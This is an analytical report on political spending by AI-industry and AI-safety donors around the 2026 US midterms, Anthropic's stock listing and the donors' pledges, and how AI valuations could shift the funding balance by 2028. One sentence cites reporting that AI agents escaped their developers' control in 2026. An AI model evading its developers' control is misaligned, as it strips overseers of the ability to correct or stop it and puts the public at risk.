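Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, as Hashim and Irwin found in its October filing. It almost certainly received none in the second quarter either. The lead super PAC's total receipts rose from $75.54 million at the end of March to $75.8 million at the end of June, an increase about equal to the bank interest the account earned each quarter. Its cash balance is also consistent with no new donations. The super PAC had $51.1 million at the end of March, according to its own filing, and Axios reported that it then transferred $20 million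 to its affiliates and had $31.5 million left at the end of June.

The last outside gift in the records is the $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz on 11 February. Donations stopped four months before the New York primary, so its result cannot have caused the halt, although it may have prolonged it.

The main failure behind the halt was that no new donors replaced the existing ones, although the network had promised in August 2025 that more firms and individuals would soon join. The existing donors had not all walked out. Andreessen Horowitz had paid everything it is known to have promised, and the Brockmans had paid half of their $50 million.

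Donations may have stopped because the network had already raised far more than it was spending. But Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, also had a large balance in early 2024, and its donors still gave it $85 million that May. Leading the Future received almost nothing in the same months of its own election cycle.

These figures would not include any gifts to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. They may also omit a new donor to Building the Future, the network's super PAC for candidates who support data centres. Transformer found that the super PAC had spent $2.51 million, but that money could have come from elsewhere in the network.

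### Brockman's withdrawal

According to Stan, Leading the Future told the New York Times in February that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter. It did not arrive in that quarter or the next. In May, Brockman said in an interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

OpenAI's staff were also unhappy. Some saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation, although Brockman said he had donated personally. On 1 June, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a draft blog post about political activity, Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. In the published post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it.

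Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack that he felt terrible the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". If OpenAI published the post soon after Kwon's preview, he sent this message before the New York primary.

Staff pressure is the best-supported explanation for Brockman's decision, because he linked the two. Guardrails Alliance also credited pressure from inside and outside the company. But the payment was already late by the end of March, so Brockman may have had doubts before the June argument. His wording does not rule out another donation.

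What he could afford had little to do with this, since the missing gift was less than 0.1% of the value of his stake in OpenAI. In the formula for political money, his wealth rose while the share of it he gave to this cause fell to zero.

His case also suggests a limit on political giving that is specific to AI companies. An investor such as Marc Andreessen can fund a campaign without asking AI researchers, but a lab's president depends on researchers whom rival companies would gladly hire, and many of them want the regulation he is paying to prevent. A higher valuation doesn't remove this problem, and may make it worse if staff who have sold shares feel freer to object or leave.

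The public did not learn of the decision until 30 September, so for more than three months rivals and politicians had reason to believe that Leading the Future would receive another $25 million. The safety donors who gave in late June were partly responding to this expected donation, which never arrived.

### Doubts among other donors

Sam Altman told Politico, in an interview published in early October, that AI money in politics was clearly not working. ИноСМИ, a Russian press-translation site, put the same phrase in the headline of its version, *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026). Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated the remark as an admission of failure. Altman is not among Leading the Future's disclosed donors, so he was judging other people's spending, including that of OpenAI's president.

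A week later Ron Conway, who had given the network $500,000, also had second thoughts. Hashim and Irwin reported that Jay Carney, who works for him, said Conway regretted the donation. They thought Leading the Future had repeated Fairshake's mistake of recruiting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan choices. Conway's gift was small, but he is a major Democratic donor, and losing people like him makes it harder for the network to present itself as bipartisan.

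In *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, Dayen (2026) offered the simpler explanation that the industry was cautious because its money might hurt the candidates it was meant to help. An opponent can use a donation from an unpopular industry in attack advertisements. If the harm outweighs the value of the advertising the donation pays for, a donor who wants to win should give nothing, however rich he is.

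AI progress may have contributed to this unpopularity. Hashim and Irwin blamed incidents in 2026 when AI agents escaped their developers' control, increasing public demand for regulation. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centre construction and feared for their jobs. More capable models and more data centres raise the value of AI companies, so the developments that made industry donors richer may also have made their political money less useful.

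This explanation is plausible, but the timing supports it only in part. Public anger over AI can help explain why no one gave in the summer and autumn, and why the network spent so cautiously. It is a weaker explanation for the missing payment in March. (Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, whose main funder also supports AI safety work.)

### Meta takes back $25 million

Meta's records suggest that Leading the Future's difficulties were not unique to it and that other industry funds did not grow in its place. The company took back $25 million of the $65 million it had given its political committees, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which cites the New York Times. The article gives $65 million as the total for all four committees, which settles an earlier uncertainty.

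| Meta committee | Received | Refunded in July and August 2026 | Left with the committee, before spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | $45m | $22m | $23m |
| California committee | $20m | $3m | $17m |

A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* had described both committees as dormant in June, so Meta may just have recovered money it was not using. But Meta could easily have afforded to leave the money there, so its decision is further evidence that the industry became less willing to spend in the summer, this time from a company whose employees had not publicly forced the decision.

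Some industry money probably moved to other forms of influence. Meta gave $5 million towards President Trump's White House ballroom, and Apple, Nvidia, Google and Palantir also contributed. In September, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology leaders signed a voluntary White House agreement on AI safeguards. Companies that can get what they want directly from the president have less need to elect friendly members of Congress. Campaign filings don't include gifts to the ballroom, so the industry's total spending on political influence may have fallen much less than its election spending.

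Innovation Council Action, the third large industry fund, had shown no sign of election spending by June. In the autumn, the industry side's only clear growth was Building the Future's $2.5 million, a tenth of what Meta took back.

### Spending in the general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million of this on 50 races, according to Citation Needed. The two networks spent most of their money on primaries, $50.7 million by Sledge's count.

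Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The final share was probably a little higher, because Leading the Future then spent heavily on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. It spent $5.2 million on her campaign in total, which alone is nearly 7% of the $79 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

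Stan reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in total on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Some of its choices were odd for a group that opposes regulation. For example, it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

The network also stopped attacking candidates. All $8.2 million of its negative spending went against Bores, a Democrat. Fairshake's method had relied on making politicians fear a hostile campaign. After the New York race, opponents of the AI industry had much less reason to fear Leading the Future's money.

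Defend American Jobs, the Republican affiliate of the crypto industry's Fairshake, put $72.5 million into general-election races that had been decided by mid-November, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*. That is about seven times what Leading the Future spent on the general election. Fairshake and Leading the Future share a strategist and a major donor, Andreessen Horowitz, so a general loss of faith in super PACs does not explain the AI network's restraint.

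Leading the Future probably had $20 million to $25 million left at the end of the cycle, though estimates vary. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's article, reported $34 million in cash across the network in late October. Hashim and Irwin had reported "over $20m" two weeks earlier, and Stan reported just over $20 million at the end of the cycle. The higher figure may include affiliates that the lower ones leave out. Independent expenditures also rose by $9.2 million between mid-October and the final count, which would have reduced $34 million to about $25 million.

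### Valuations and political money from August 2025 to November 2026

The next table compares the two networks' funds with the valuations of the two largest AI labs. Each money column lists the industry side first, then the safety side, with the resource ratio in brackets. Valuations up to April 2026 come from the companies' latest completed funding rounds or staff share sales, and later ones come from the Campaign Legal Center. "Filed" means outside money that super PACs reported receiving, including money from the networks' own nonprofits. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

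| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Announced | Filed | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $61.5bn | $300bn | $100m v 0 | $25m v 0 | 0 v 0 |
| December 2025 | $183bn | $500bn | $125m v – | $51m v $0.05m | – |
| April 2026 | $380bn | $852bn | $140m v $50m (2.8) | $76m v $6m (13) | $8.2m v $3.6m (2.3) |
| Early July 2026 | – | – | $140m v $80m (1.8) | $76m v $23m (3.3) | $24.7m v $20.8m (1.2) |
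| October 2026 | near $1tn | near $1tn | $140m v $100m (1.4) | $76m v at least $23m (3.3 or less) | $28.4m v $23.3m (1.2) |
| November 2026 | near $1tn | near $1tn | – | – | $37.6m v $23m to $41m (0.9 to 1.6) |

The money columns combine the networks' announcements and filings with snapshots from Citation Needed and Transformer, and dates within a row differ by up to a few weeks. The last cell is a range because other AI super PACs, some of which may not belong on the safety side, spent about $41 million of the $79 million. If they all belong there, the safety side slightly outspent Leading the Future, but if only Public First does, the ratio is at most 1.6. The ratio is probably nearer the lower end, since Curi found, using a broader definition, that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races by mid-October.

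Every ratio shifted in favour of the safety side after April. The filed ratio of industry to safety money fell from about 13 to 3.3 in three months because safety money increased while the industry's total stayed at $76 million.

OpenAI's valuation roughly doubled between December 2025 and September 2026. If donations to Leading the Future's super PACs had grown at the same rate, they would have totaled about $100 million by the autumn. They totaled $76 million, and the whole increase came from one payment in February by a venture capital firm that had probably promised it the year before.

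Differences in wealth could explain some of the change in the ratio. Molly White said the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold while OpenAI's doubled. If each side's money depended only on the value of its own company, the resource ratio would have fallen by a little over 60%.

But that calculation doesn't describe the actual donors well. Andreessen Horowitz, which gave two-thirds of Leading the Future's money, invests in hundreds of companies. Donors identified as Anthropic staff gave only a little over $3 million to Public First's super PACs, and most of the safety side's donors are unknown. A slower rise in wealth also can't explain why industry donors gave nothing for seven months, since they were still getting richer.

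The table has other weaknesses as evidence. Six dates are too few for a statistical estimate, and each row repeats most of the row before it because the money columns are running totals. The safety side started from zero, so its percentage growth was bound to be rapid and is little evidence of how its donors respond to wealth. Much of its money also arrived just before the New York primary, when donations would be expected to rise even if AI valuations had been flat. The valuations date from each company's last share sale, and donors may have expected the higher prices months earlier.

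The largest gap in the data is the money held by nonprofits. If Build American AI kept raising tens of millions of dollars after April, the industry side's donations continued out of public view. A large hidden increase seems unlikely, because the network had announced its total three times in the previous eight months but did not announce a new one.

On the industry side, this period contradicts the simple claim that funds rise with valuations. The evidence on the safety side fits the claim but supports it only weakly, because safety donors had two other strong reasons to give. They faced an opponent with a large fund, and they wanted to save a candidate. They could also give less if industry donations don't resume.

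### How each side read the results

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It could cite South Carolina and that day's local ballot measures on data centres, 40 of 41 of which went against the data centres. Donors who accept this reading have a reason to give again, since they seem to be winning, but they may also see less need to.

The congressional results are weaker evidence against AI political spending than they seem, because Republican candidates did badly in general that year. Most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, including Public First's. The Republican group SLF PAC, the biggest spender in PaidForPolitics' list, spent only 3% of its $345 million on winners, while the Democratic group WinSenate spent all of its $282 million on winners. An industry donor could reasonably blame the losses on the network's choice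 of party for 2026 rather than on AI money itself.

Leading the Future said in July that its resources would let it keep building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By early December, no large donor on either side appeared to have publicly promised a sum for 2028. Hashim and Irwin expected Leading the Future and its remaining donors to regroup with a more partisan plan for that election. This was a guess, but a plausible one, because the network still has at least $20 million and a fund that openly favours one party would no longer need donors like Conway.

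## November 2026: what Anthropic's stock market listing adds to each side

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, sixteen days after the midterms. The offering of 980 million shares at $83 each raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it. At that price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 on the third day of trading. That fall cut the value of the seven founders' shares by about $40 billion, roughly 500 times what AI super PACs had spent on the midterms.

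The listing makes safety-minded shareholders richer on paper, and it will eventually let them sell their shares whenever they like. But they have promised much of this wealth to charities, which cannot fund political campaigns.

### What the founders, staff and company have promised

The founders have each pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to philanthropy. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the offer price, these shares were worth $140 billion, an average of about $20 billion per founder, and the pledged part was worth $112 billion. In January, Forbes put each founder's fortune at $3.7 billion, according to *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026).

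About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for donating shares to charity. The company matches pledges from longer-serving employees three to one, and those from newer employees one to one. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company, at $95 a share. That is 2.3 matching shares for each pledged share, so about two-thirds of the pledged shares must qualify for the three-to-one match.

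The match makes political giving expensive relative to charity. If a longer-serving employee gives $1 of shares to charity, charity gains $4. That employee would prefer to give to an election campaign only if they thought a dollar of campaign money was more than four times as useful as a dollar of charity, even before counting the tax relief on charitable gifts. Other shareholders pay for the match, because Anthropic funds it with its own shares. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company disclosed the cost to prospective investors as a non-cash expense.

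Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the offer price. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns, not a charity, so charity law would not stop it from making political gifts. But Anthropic promises in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) not to use any of the fund's Anthropic shares to pay for lobbying or political giving in any country.

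The two best-known early investors add little campaign money to this total. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The stake was then reportedly worth about $500 million. It would now be worth up to $4 billion if that estimate used Anthropic's September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, or up to $12 billion if it used the $61.5 billion valuation from earlier that year. Both figures are upper limits because later funding rounds diluted existing shareholders. Jaan Tallinn's stake is harder to value because he may have sold some of it, and the ban on foreign donors probably keeps it out of super PACs.

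The next table separates the money by whether it could pay for campaigns.

| Shares | Value at $83 | When holders can sell or give them | Could they pay for campaigns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, pledged | $112bn | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Not once a charity has them |
| Founders, not pledged | $28bn | Same | Yes |
| Staff, pledged | about $20bn | Mostly by May 2027 | No |
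| Company match | about $46bn | As staff donate | No |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | No timetable | No, by company policy |
| Staff, not pledged | No reliable figure | Mostly by May 2027 | Yes |

Charity and the Public Benefit Fund account for $248 billion of the $276 billion in the first five rows, or 90%.

### What shareholders can sell now

Most of the wealth still cannot be spent. A lock-up of up to 180 days covers most shareholders. It ends by 17 May 2027, or sooner if the company's first-quarter results trigger an early release. The founders' lock-up can last up to 365 days, although they may sell some shares after about 180. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before the spring, Pollard reported, so they cannot avoid the delay by donating them directly to an advocacy nonprofit.

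Staff had one earlier chance to raise a lot of cash. In February 2026 Anthropic opened a tender offer that let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer. A donation adviser who drew partly on private information later estimated that they sold about $5 billion, with a limit of $10 million per person before tax. Employees' donor-advised funds sold only another $250 million because their sales were also limited.

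The tender offer therefore paid staff about 20 times as much in cash as it paid into their charitable accounts. Staff could legally have spent all of the after-tax cash on politics. By October, their recorded gifts to AI-related campaigns and committees came to $5.29 million, about 0.1% of the $5 billion. The lock-up cannot explain such a low share, because staff had already received this money.

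The offering itself may have produced more cash. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before listing, states that existing shareholders planned to sell shares alongside the company. The October version left the number of shares blank.

Anthropic's own money is not subject to a lock-up. The company had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its two gifts to Public First Action equal 0.03% of that. Anthropic could give many times as much, but it has so far chosen to keep its gifts out of elections. The ban on political contributions by federal contractors may leave it little choice.

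### How much would go to AI safety

Charitable money can still help a political movement indirectly. A charity may pay for policy research, or fund an advocacy nonprofit's public education work as long as none of that money is spent on campaigns. Like Anthropic's restricted gifts, such a grant can let the nonprofit spend more of its other money on elections.

But Anthropic's shareholders do not plan to give everything to AI safety. Fore reported that Dario Amodei presented the founders' pledge mainly as a response to inequality, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Groups working on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for donations from Anthropic staff. Pollard cites comments by the Treasury secretary that at least one founder will give to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. That gift could improve the company's relations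 with the White House without funding the safety side's campaigns.

Anthropic's priorities look similar. It has pledged $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. These pledges total $400 million, ten times its gifts to Public First Action.

The same donation adviser tried to estimate how much of Anthropic's value would eventually support AI safety. The adviser guessed that founders owned 10% of the company, staff 24% and outside investors 66%, and then estimated how much of each group's holdings would go to useful safety work:

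| Owners | Share of Anthropic | Part going to useful AI safety work | Share of Anthropic going to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 24% | 14% | 3.4% |
| Outside investors | 66% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The adviser rounded the total down to 7% of the company. At the listing valuation, that stake is worth about $105 billion, or 65 times the $1.6 billion that the adviser expected donors to give AI safety nonprofits in 2026.

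The adviser stressed that these were quick guesses, and the staff figures look particularly doubtful. A 24% stake would be worth $360 billion, or nearly $70 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, though some of it could belong to former employees or be shares that staff have not yet earned. The adviser also thought staff had pledged 65% of their holdings to charity, which would be more than $230 billion, about ten times TechCrunch's estimate.

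One calculation assumed that Anthropic staff would donate half their wealth. A critic called this ten times too high, because even people who take well-paid jobs in order to donate typically give about 5% of their income. The critic also pointed out that senior people hold most of the shares and may be less altruistic than average, but expected staff to give sooner than most rich people because many employees think very powerful AI will arrive soon.

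In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, calculated that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, according to Pollard. Over a two-year election cycle, 0.1% of that would be $74 million, nearly as much as outside donors had given Leading the Future's super PACs in total. But Ransohoff's figure counts intended gifts to every cause, and most of the money would probably go to charities.

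If safety research cannot absorb all this money, some donors may turn to politics. The adviser estimated that about $7 billion today, invested well, would be enough to fund AI safety nonprofits until machines surpass humans at nearly everything. Donors who accept this estimate have little reason to save their uncommitted money for research grants. But they could not give campaigns any money they had already put in a charitable account.

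### What remains for politics

The founders have promised $112 billion to philanthropy and kept $28 billion for themselves. One-thousandth of the pledge is $112 million, close to the $125 million that Leading the Future announced for 2025, which shows how small campaign budgets are beside these fortunes. But the $28 billion is the better figure to compare with political spending, because the pledged money is meant for philanthropy.

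Only 0.27% of the founders' $28 billion would match the $75.85 million that outside donors had given Leading the Future's super PACs. The next table applies to that $28 billion the share of wealth that each of three known donors has given to politics. Amodei's share assumes that the founders own equal stakes and excludes pledged wealth.

| Donor | Share of wealth given to AI super PACs | Same share of $28bn |
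|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 0.025% | $7m |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | 0.08% | $22m |
| Marc Andreessen | 1.3% | $364m |

The difference in giving rates between the first and last rows affects the total far more than any likely change in Anthropic's share price would. If the shares doubled and the founders gave at Amodei's rate, they would contribute $14 million. If the shares halved and they gave at Andreessen's rate, they would contribute $182 million.

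The staff's potential giving is harder to estimate because nobody knows how much unpledged stock they have. If they sold $50 billion of shares in 2027 and gave the same 0.1% to politics as they did after the tender offer, they would contribute about $53 million, ten times as much as in the 2026 cycle. Most of the increase would have to go to super PACs or nonprofits, because the law limits gifts to candidates.

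More staff would also have to become political donors. About 2,600 employees take part in the charitable programme, but only about 70 had made political donations by the end of March 2026. Many of the others may support AI safety but not want to fund elections, or may disagree with the safety side about regulation.

Moskovitz can give before the lock-up ends. Transformer's comparison of his wealth with the founders' pledge implies he had about $10 billion in early 2026. Giving 1% of that would be about $100 million, about as much as Public First Action's donors and Anthropic had announced in total. He is not among the large named donors to the safety super PACs, although he could have given to the nonprofit anonymously.

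### What the industry side owns

Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion in May 2026, slightly more than all seven Anthropic founders together have kept for themselves. The industry side can therefore raise the same amount from far fewer rich donors.

OpenAI's shares were still harder to sell than Anthropic's, although OpenAI was preparing its own listing. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Anthropic could be one of three American companies to list above $1 trillion that year. No company had ever listed at that value on an American exchange. Anthropic's main private rivals were OpenAI and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns Elon Musk's AI business xAI. An OpenAI listing would eventually let Brockman sell shares whenever he liked, but he gave $25 million in 2025 without one, and he cancelled the second gift for reasons other than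 illiquidity.

An OpenAI listing would also enrich employees who support regulation. The company paid its workers an average of $1.5 million each in shares, according to Fore. Its staff had given about $600,000 to the safety side by the autumn, when few of them could have sold much stock. So only part of OpenAI's value is industry-side wealth. A large part of the company also belongs to its parent charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which cannot fund campaigns.

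Andreessen Horowitz's yearly fees could already cover its political gifts, but the firm also takes a share of the profit when its investments succeed. Venture capital firms typically take about 20%, or about $2 billion of every $10 billion in profit. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and many other technology companies, and new listings would turn some of those profits into cash. It could then afford to give far more than the $50 million it has given Leading the Future.

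The large technology companies don't need a listing to fund political groups. Axios reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, and one-thousandth of that would pay for a network the size of Leading the Future. But Google and Nvidia are not among Leading the Future's disclosed donors, and Meta has taken back part of what it gave its own committees.

Musk's wealth is the hardest to assign to either side. Fore put it at nearly $700 billion in January 2026, so 0.1% of it would be nearly $700 million. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump, which shows he is willing to give on that scale. But he also supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. If he funded either network, his money could outweigh everything else in this comparison.

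| Fortune or company | Size | Known gifts for AI politics | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders and staff | $28bn unpledged for founders, unknown for staff | $5.29m | Safety |
| Anthropic | $131bn on hand before listing | $40m, barred from elections | Safety |
| The Brockmans | Close to $30bn in OpenAI shares | $25m | Industry |
| Andreessen Horowitz | About $46bn under management in 2025 | $50m | Industry |
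| Meta | $201bn revenue in 2025 | $40m after refunds | Industry |
| Google and Nvidia | Far larger than either network | None to Leading the Future disclosed | Unclear |
| Elon Musk | Nearly $700bn in January 2026 | None to either network disclosed | Unclear |

These amounts are not directly comparable, because a venture capital firm manages other people's money and a company must spend most of its revenue on running its business. Even so, the richest people have not given the most. Andreessen and Horowitz are much poorer than Musk or Brockman, but their firm has given more to this contest than anyone else.

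AI fortunes do not always rise together. On 23 November the Nasdaq rose by about 6% after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, while Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4%, Canelakes reported. One day is weak evidence about the long run, but it shows that safety donors with nearly all their wealth in Anthropic can miss gains that make industry donors richer.

### Whether the donors will follow through

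The founders do not have to keep their pledge. The listing documents call the promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when, how much or to whom they will give. Fore notes that critics say most signers of the Giving Pledge, a similar promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, have yet to do so.

If the founders broke their pledge, as charities fear, more money would be available for politics, because they could legally spend any of the $112 billion on elections. They might also fund some political work while keeping the pledge. Sataua reports that they may use "other philanthropic vehicles" besides charities and foundations, and a founder could argue that this includes an advocacy nonprofit such as Public First Action.

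Slow giving is a more relevant doubt. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend towards "modest giving or inaction" at first because they are busy and have too many options. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". Donor-advised funds can add to the delay because the law sets no minimum annual payout for them.

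Anthropic's donors may give sooner, for several reasons. Soskis thought the sense of "extreme peril" around AI should make them feel more urgency than earlier generations. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, said people in AI were already giving. Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark have promised to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg also set up large philanthropies around the time of Facebook's listing instead of waiting until they retired.

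Political giving should also be quicker than charity. A donor who wants to cure a disease has to find people who can use the money well, whereas a super PAC can spend $10 million on advertising within weeks. Donors also face election deadlines, and Anthropic staff rushed to give before the New York primary. So the founders could become major political donors in 2027 even if they take decades to honour their pledge.

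New donors could also replace old ones. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that money from Anthropic would soon make other people's donations less valuable, so they should give more beforehand. He was writing about charities, but the same reasoning applies to the people who already fund safety campaigns. If they expect Anthropic staff to pay for everything in 2028, they may cut their own gifts, and the safety side's total would rise by less than the staff contribute.

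### Donors who own the company they want to regulate

The listing makes the safety side's conflict of interest larger and easier to measure. If a new law cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, the founders' pledge would be worth $11 billion less, and all the charitable commitments together would be worth about $25 billion less. That $25 billion is about 250 times what Public First Action's donors and Anthropic had announced by July. A donor could sincerely believe that defending the share price does more good than passing the law, because the shares pay for so much charity.

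The conflict may affect which safety groups get money more than how much the safety side gets in total. In Transformer, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US accused Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz's main grantmaker, of refusing to fund her group because the refusal served Anthropic's interests. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, has argued on practical grounds for helping companies reduce risk in ways that do not slow them down. Critics see this as motivated reasoning, but he could still be right, since companies are more likely to adopt measures that require little sacrifice.

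Some organisations have reason to refuse the money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it does not accept donations from AI companies or their executives, and that it has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. An effective altruist warned that critics could portray political groups funded by Anthropic staff as a lobbying arm for the company's shareholders. Opponents of AI companies already used industry donations against candidates in 2026, and they could do the same with gifts from Anthropic's newly rich staff.

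Outside shareholders may now press Anthropic to be more cautious about safety politics. Mowshowitz thought the company had played down the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety when it wrote its S-1, to look like a normal company. Shareholders who bought for profit have a reason to object if Anthropic pays for campaigns to regulate it more strictly.

But they probably can't stop it, because the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. An independent trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can also appoint a majority of the board. Anthropic made its second gift to Public First Action and called for binding rules when a listing was already under way. This is evidence that the conflict had not yet made the company oppose every costly rule, though rules that bind all frontier developers may hurt its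 rivals just as much.

### The argument for selling early

Selling their shares would reduce the donors' conflict of interest, and the founders could sell without giving up any control of the company. As Sataua explained, a founder can sell or give away 98% of the shares they held at the listing, leaving less money tied to the share price, and still help decide how to cast the special share's votes.

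The donation adviser argued on financial grounds for selling Anthropic shares as soon as the lock-up ends. These shares probably make up most of the wealth of donors who care about the long-term future, so these donors will tend to gain and lose wealth together. *When to diversify?* warned about this problem, and the listing has made it much larger.

The second reason, which the adviser thought was about five times as important though some colleagues disagreed, is that donors may be able to earn more elsewhere for the same risk. Another investor in the debate guessed that Anthropic's shares are three to five times as risky as a fund that holds the whole stock market. If the true figure is three, a donor could take the same risk by borrowing money to hold three times as much of the market fund. Anthropic's return above the cost of borrowing would then have to be about three times the market's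 for its shares to be the better choice.

Selling 10% of Anthropic over six months would lower the share price by about 8%, according to a rough estimate. Investors might also lose confidence if they saw the founders selling. Many employees also seem to think the company is worth more than its price. Transformer reported that before the listing, would-be buyers struggled to find staff willing to sell.

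For election spending, safety donors have a stronger case for selling Anthropic shares than for leaving AI altogether. They would be in the worst position if OpenAI and other rivals overtook Anthropic, because they would become poorer while industry donors became richer. Moving all their money into government bonds would avoid losses on Anthropic, but they would still fall behind in an AI boom. A broad mix of AI shares, including shares in companies whose owners fund the other side, would do more to keep the two sides' wealth rising together.

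## 2027 and 2028: the ratio under fast progress, slow progress and a crash

The safety side's best-known donors probably hold most of their wealth in Anthropic shares, while the industry side's largest donors also have fee income or money from earlier companies. If AI share prices move sharply before the November 2028 elections, the two sides' funds should therefore change by different amounts. A small model can estimate the difference, although its inputs are guesses.

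### A model with different exposure to AI shares

Suppose AI valuations multiply by k and a donor has a share a of their wealth in AI. If the donor's other assets keep their value, the donor's wealth multiplies by

1 + a(k − 1)

In this illustration, industry donors have half their wealth in AI and safety donors have 90% of theirs. Donors can sell the same share of their wealth as before and give the same share of it to politics. The starting sums, both reported by Axios, are $140 million for Leading the Future (April 2026) and $80 million for Public First Action (June 2026).

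| Scenario | k | Industry wealth | Safety wealth | Change in the ratio | Industry v safety money | Resource ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | $140m v $80m | 1.75 |
| Fast progress | 3 | ×2.00 | ×2.80 | ×0.71 | $280m v $224m | 1.25 |
| Slow progress | 1.2 | ×1.10 | ×1.18 | ×0.93 | $154m v $94m | 1.63 |
| Crash | 0.3 | ×0.65 | ×0.37 | ×1.76 | $91m v $30m | 3.07 |

A boom helps the safety side and a crash hurts it. The table's crash is a 70% fall, slightly smaller than the Nasdaq's between 2000 and 2002. AI shares could plausibly fall that far. Pollard cited high borrowing costs, the turmoil at Nvidia and warnings about AI's dangers as reasons for the sector's volatility.

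A crash in AI shares could change the ratio more than a boom could. Industry donors hold 50% of their wealth in AI shares and safety donors hold 90%, so however high the shares go, the ratio can't fall below 0.56 of its starting value (50% divided by 90%). If the shares became worthless, industry donors would keep half their wealth and safety donors a tenth, so the ratio would rise to five times its starting value.

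The industry side's lead in dollars starts at $60 million and stays between $56 million and $61 million in all three scenarios, because AI wealth supplies about $70 million of each side's money at the start. A safety fundraiser who tracked only this lead would miss the difference between the boom and the crash.

### When the result reverses

In this model, a boom lowers the ratio only if safety donors hold a larger share of their wealth in AI than industry donors do. If the shares are equal, the ratio stays the same, and if industry donors hold the larger share, it rises. The next table shows how the ratio changes under other assumptions. A number below 1 favours the safety side.

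| Assumption | Fast progress | Slow progress | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry 50% in AI, safety 90% | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.76 |
| Industry 90% in AI, safety 50% | 1.40 | 1.07 | 0.57 |
| Safety donors sell until 30% is in AI | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.82 |
| Industry money does not depend on AI shares | 0.36 | 0.85 | 2.70 |
| Industry giving responds more to wealth | 1.69 | 1.06 | 0.86 |

The last row uses the original exposures but sets wealth elasticity at 1.5 for industry donors and 0.5 for safety donors. The result reverses once the industry side's elasticity is about 1.5 times the safety side's in a boom, or 2.3 times in a crash.

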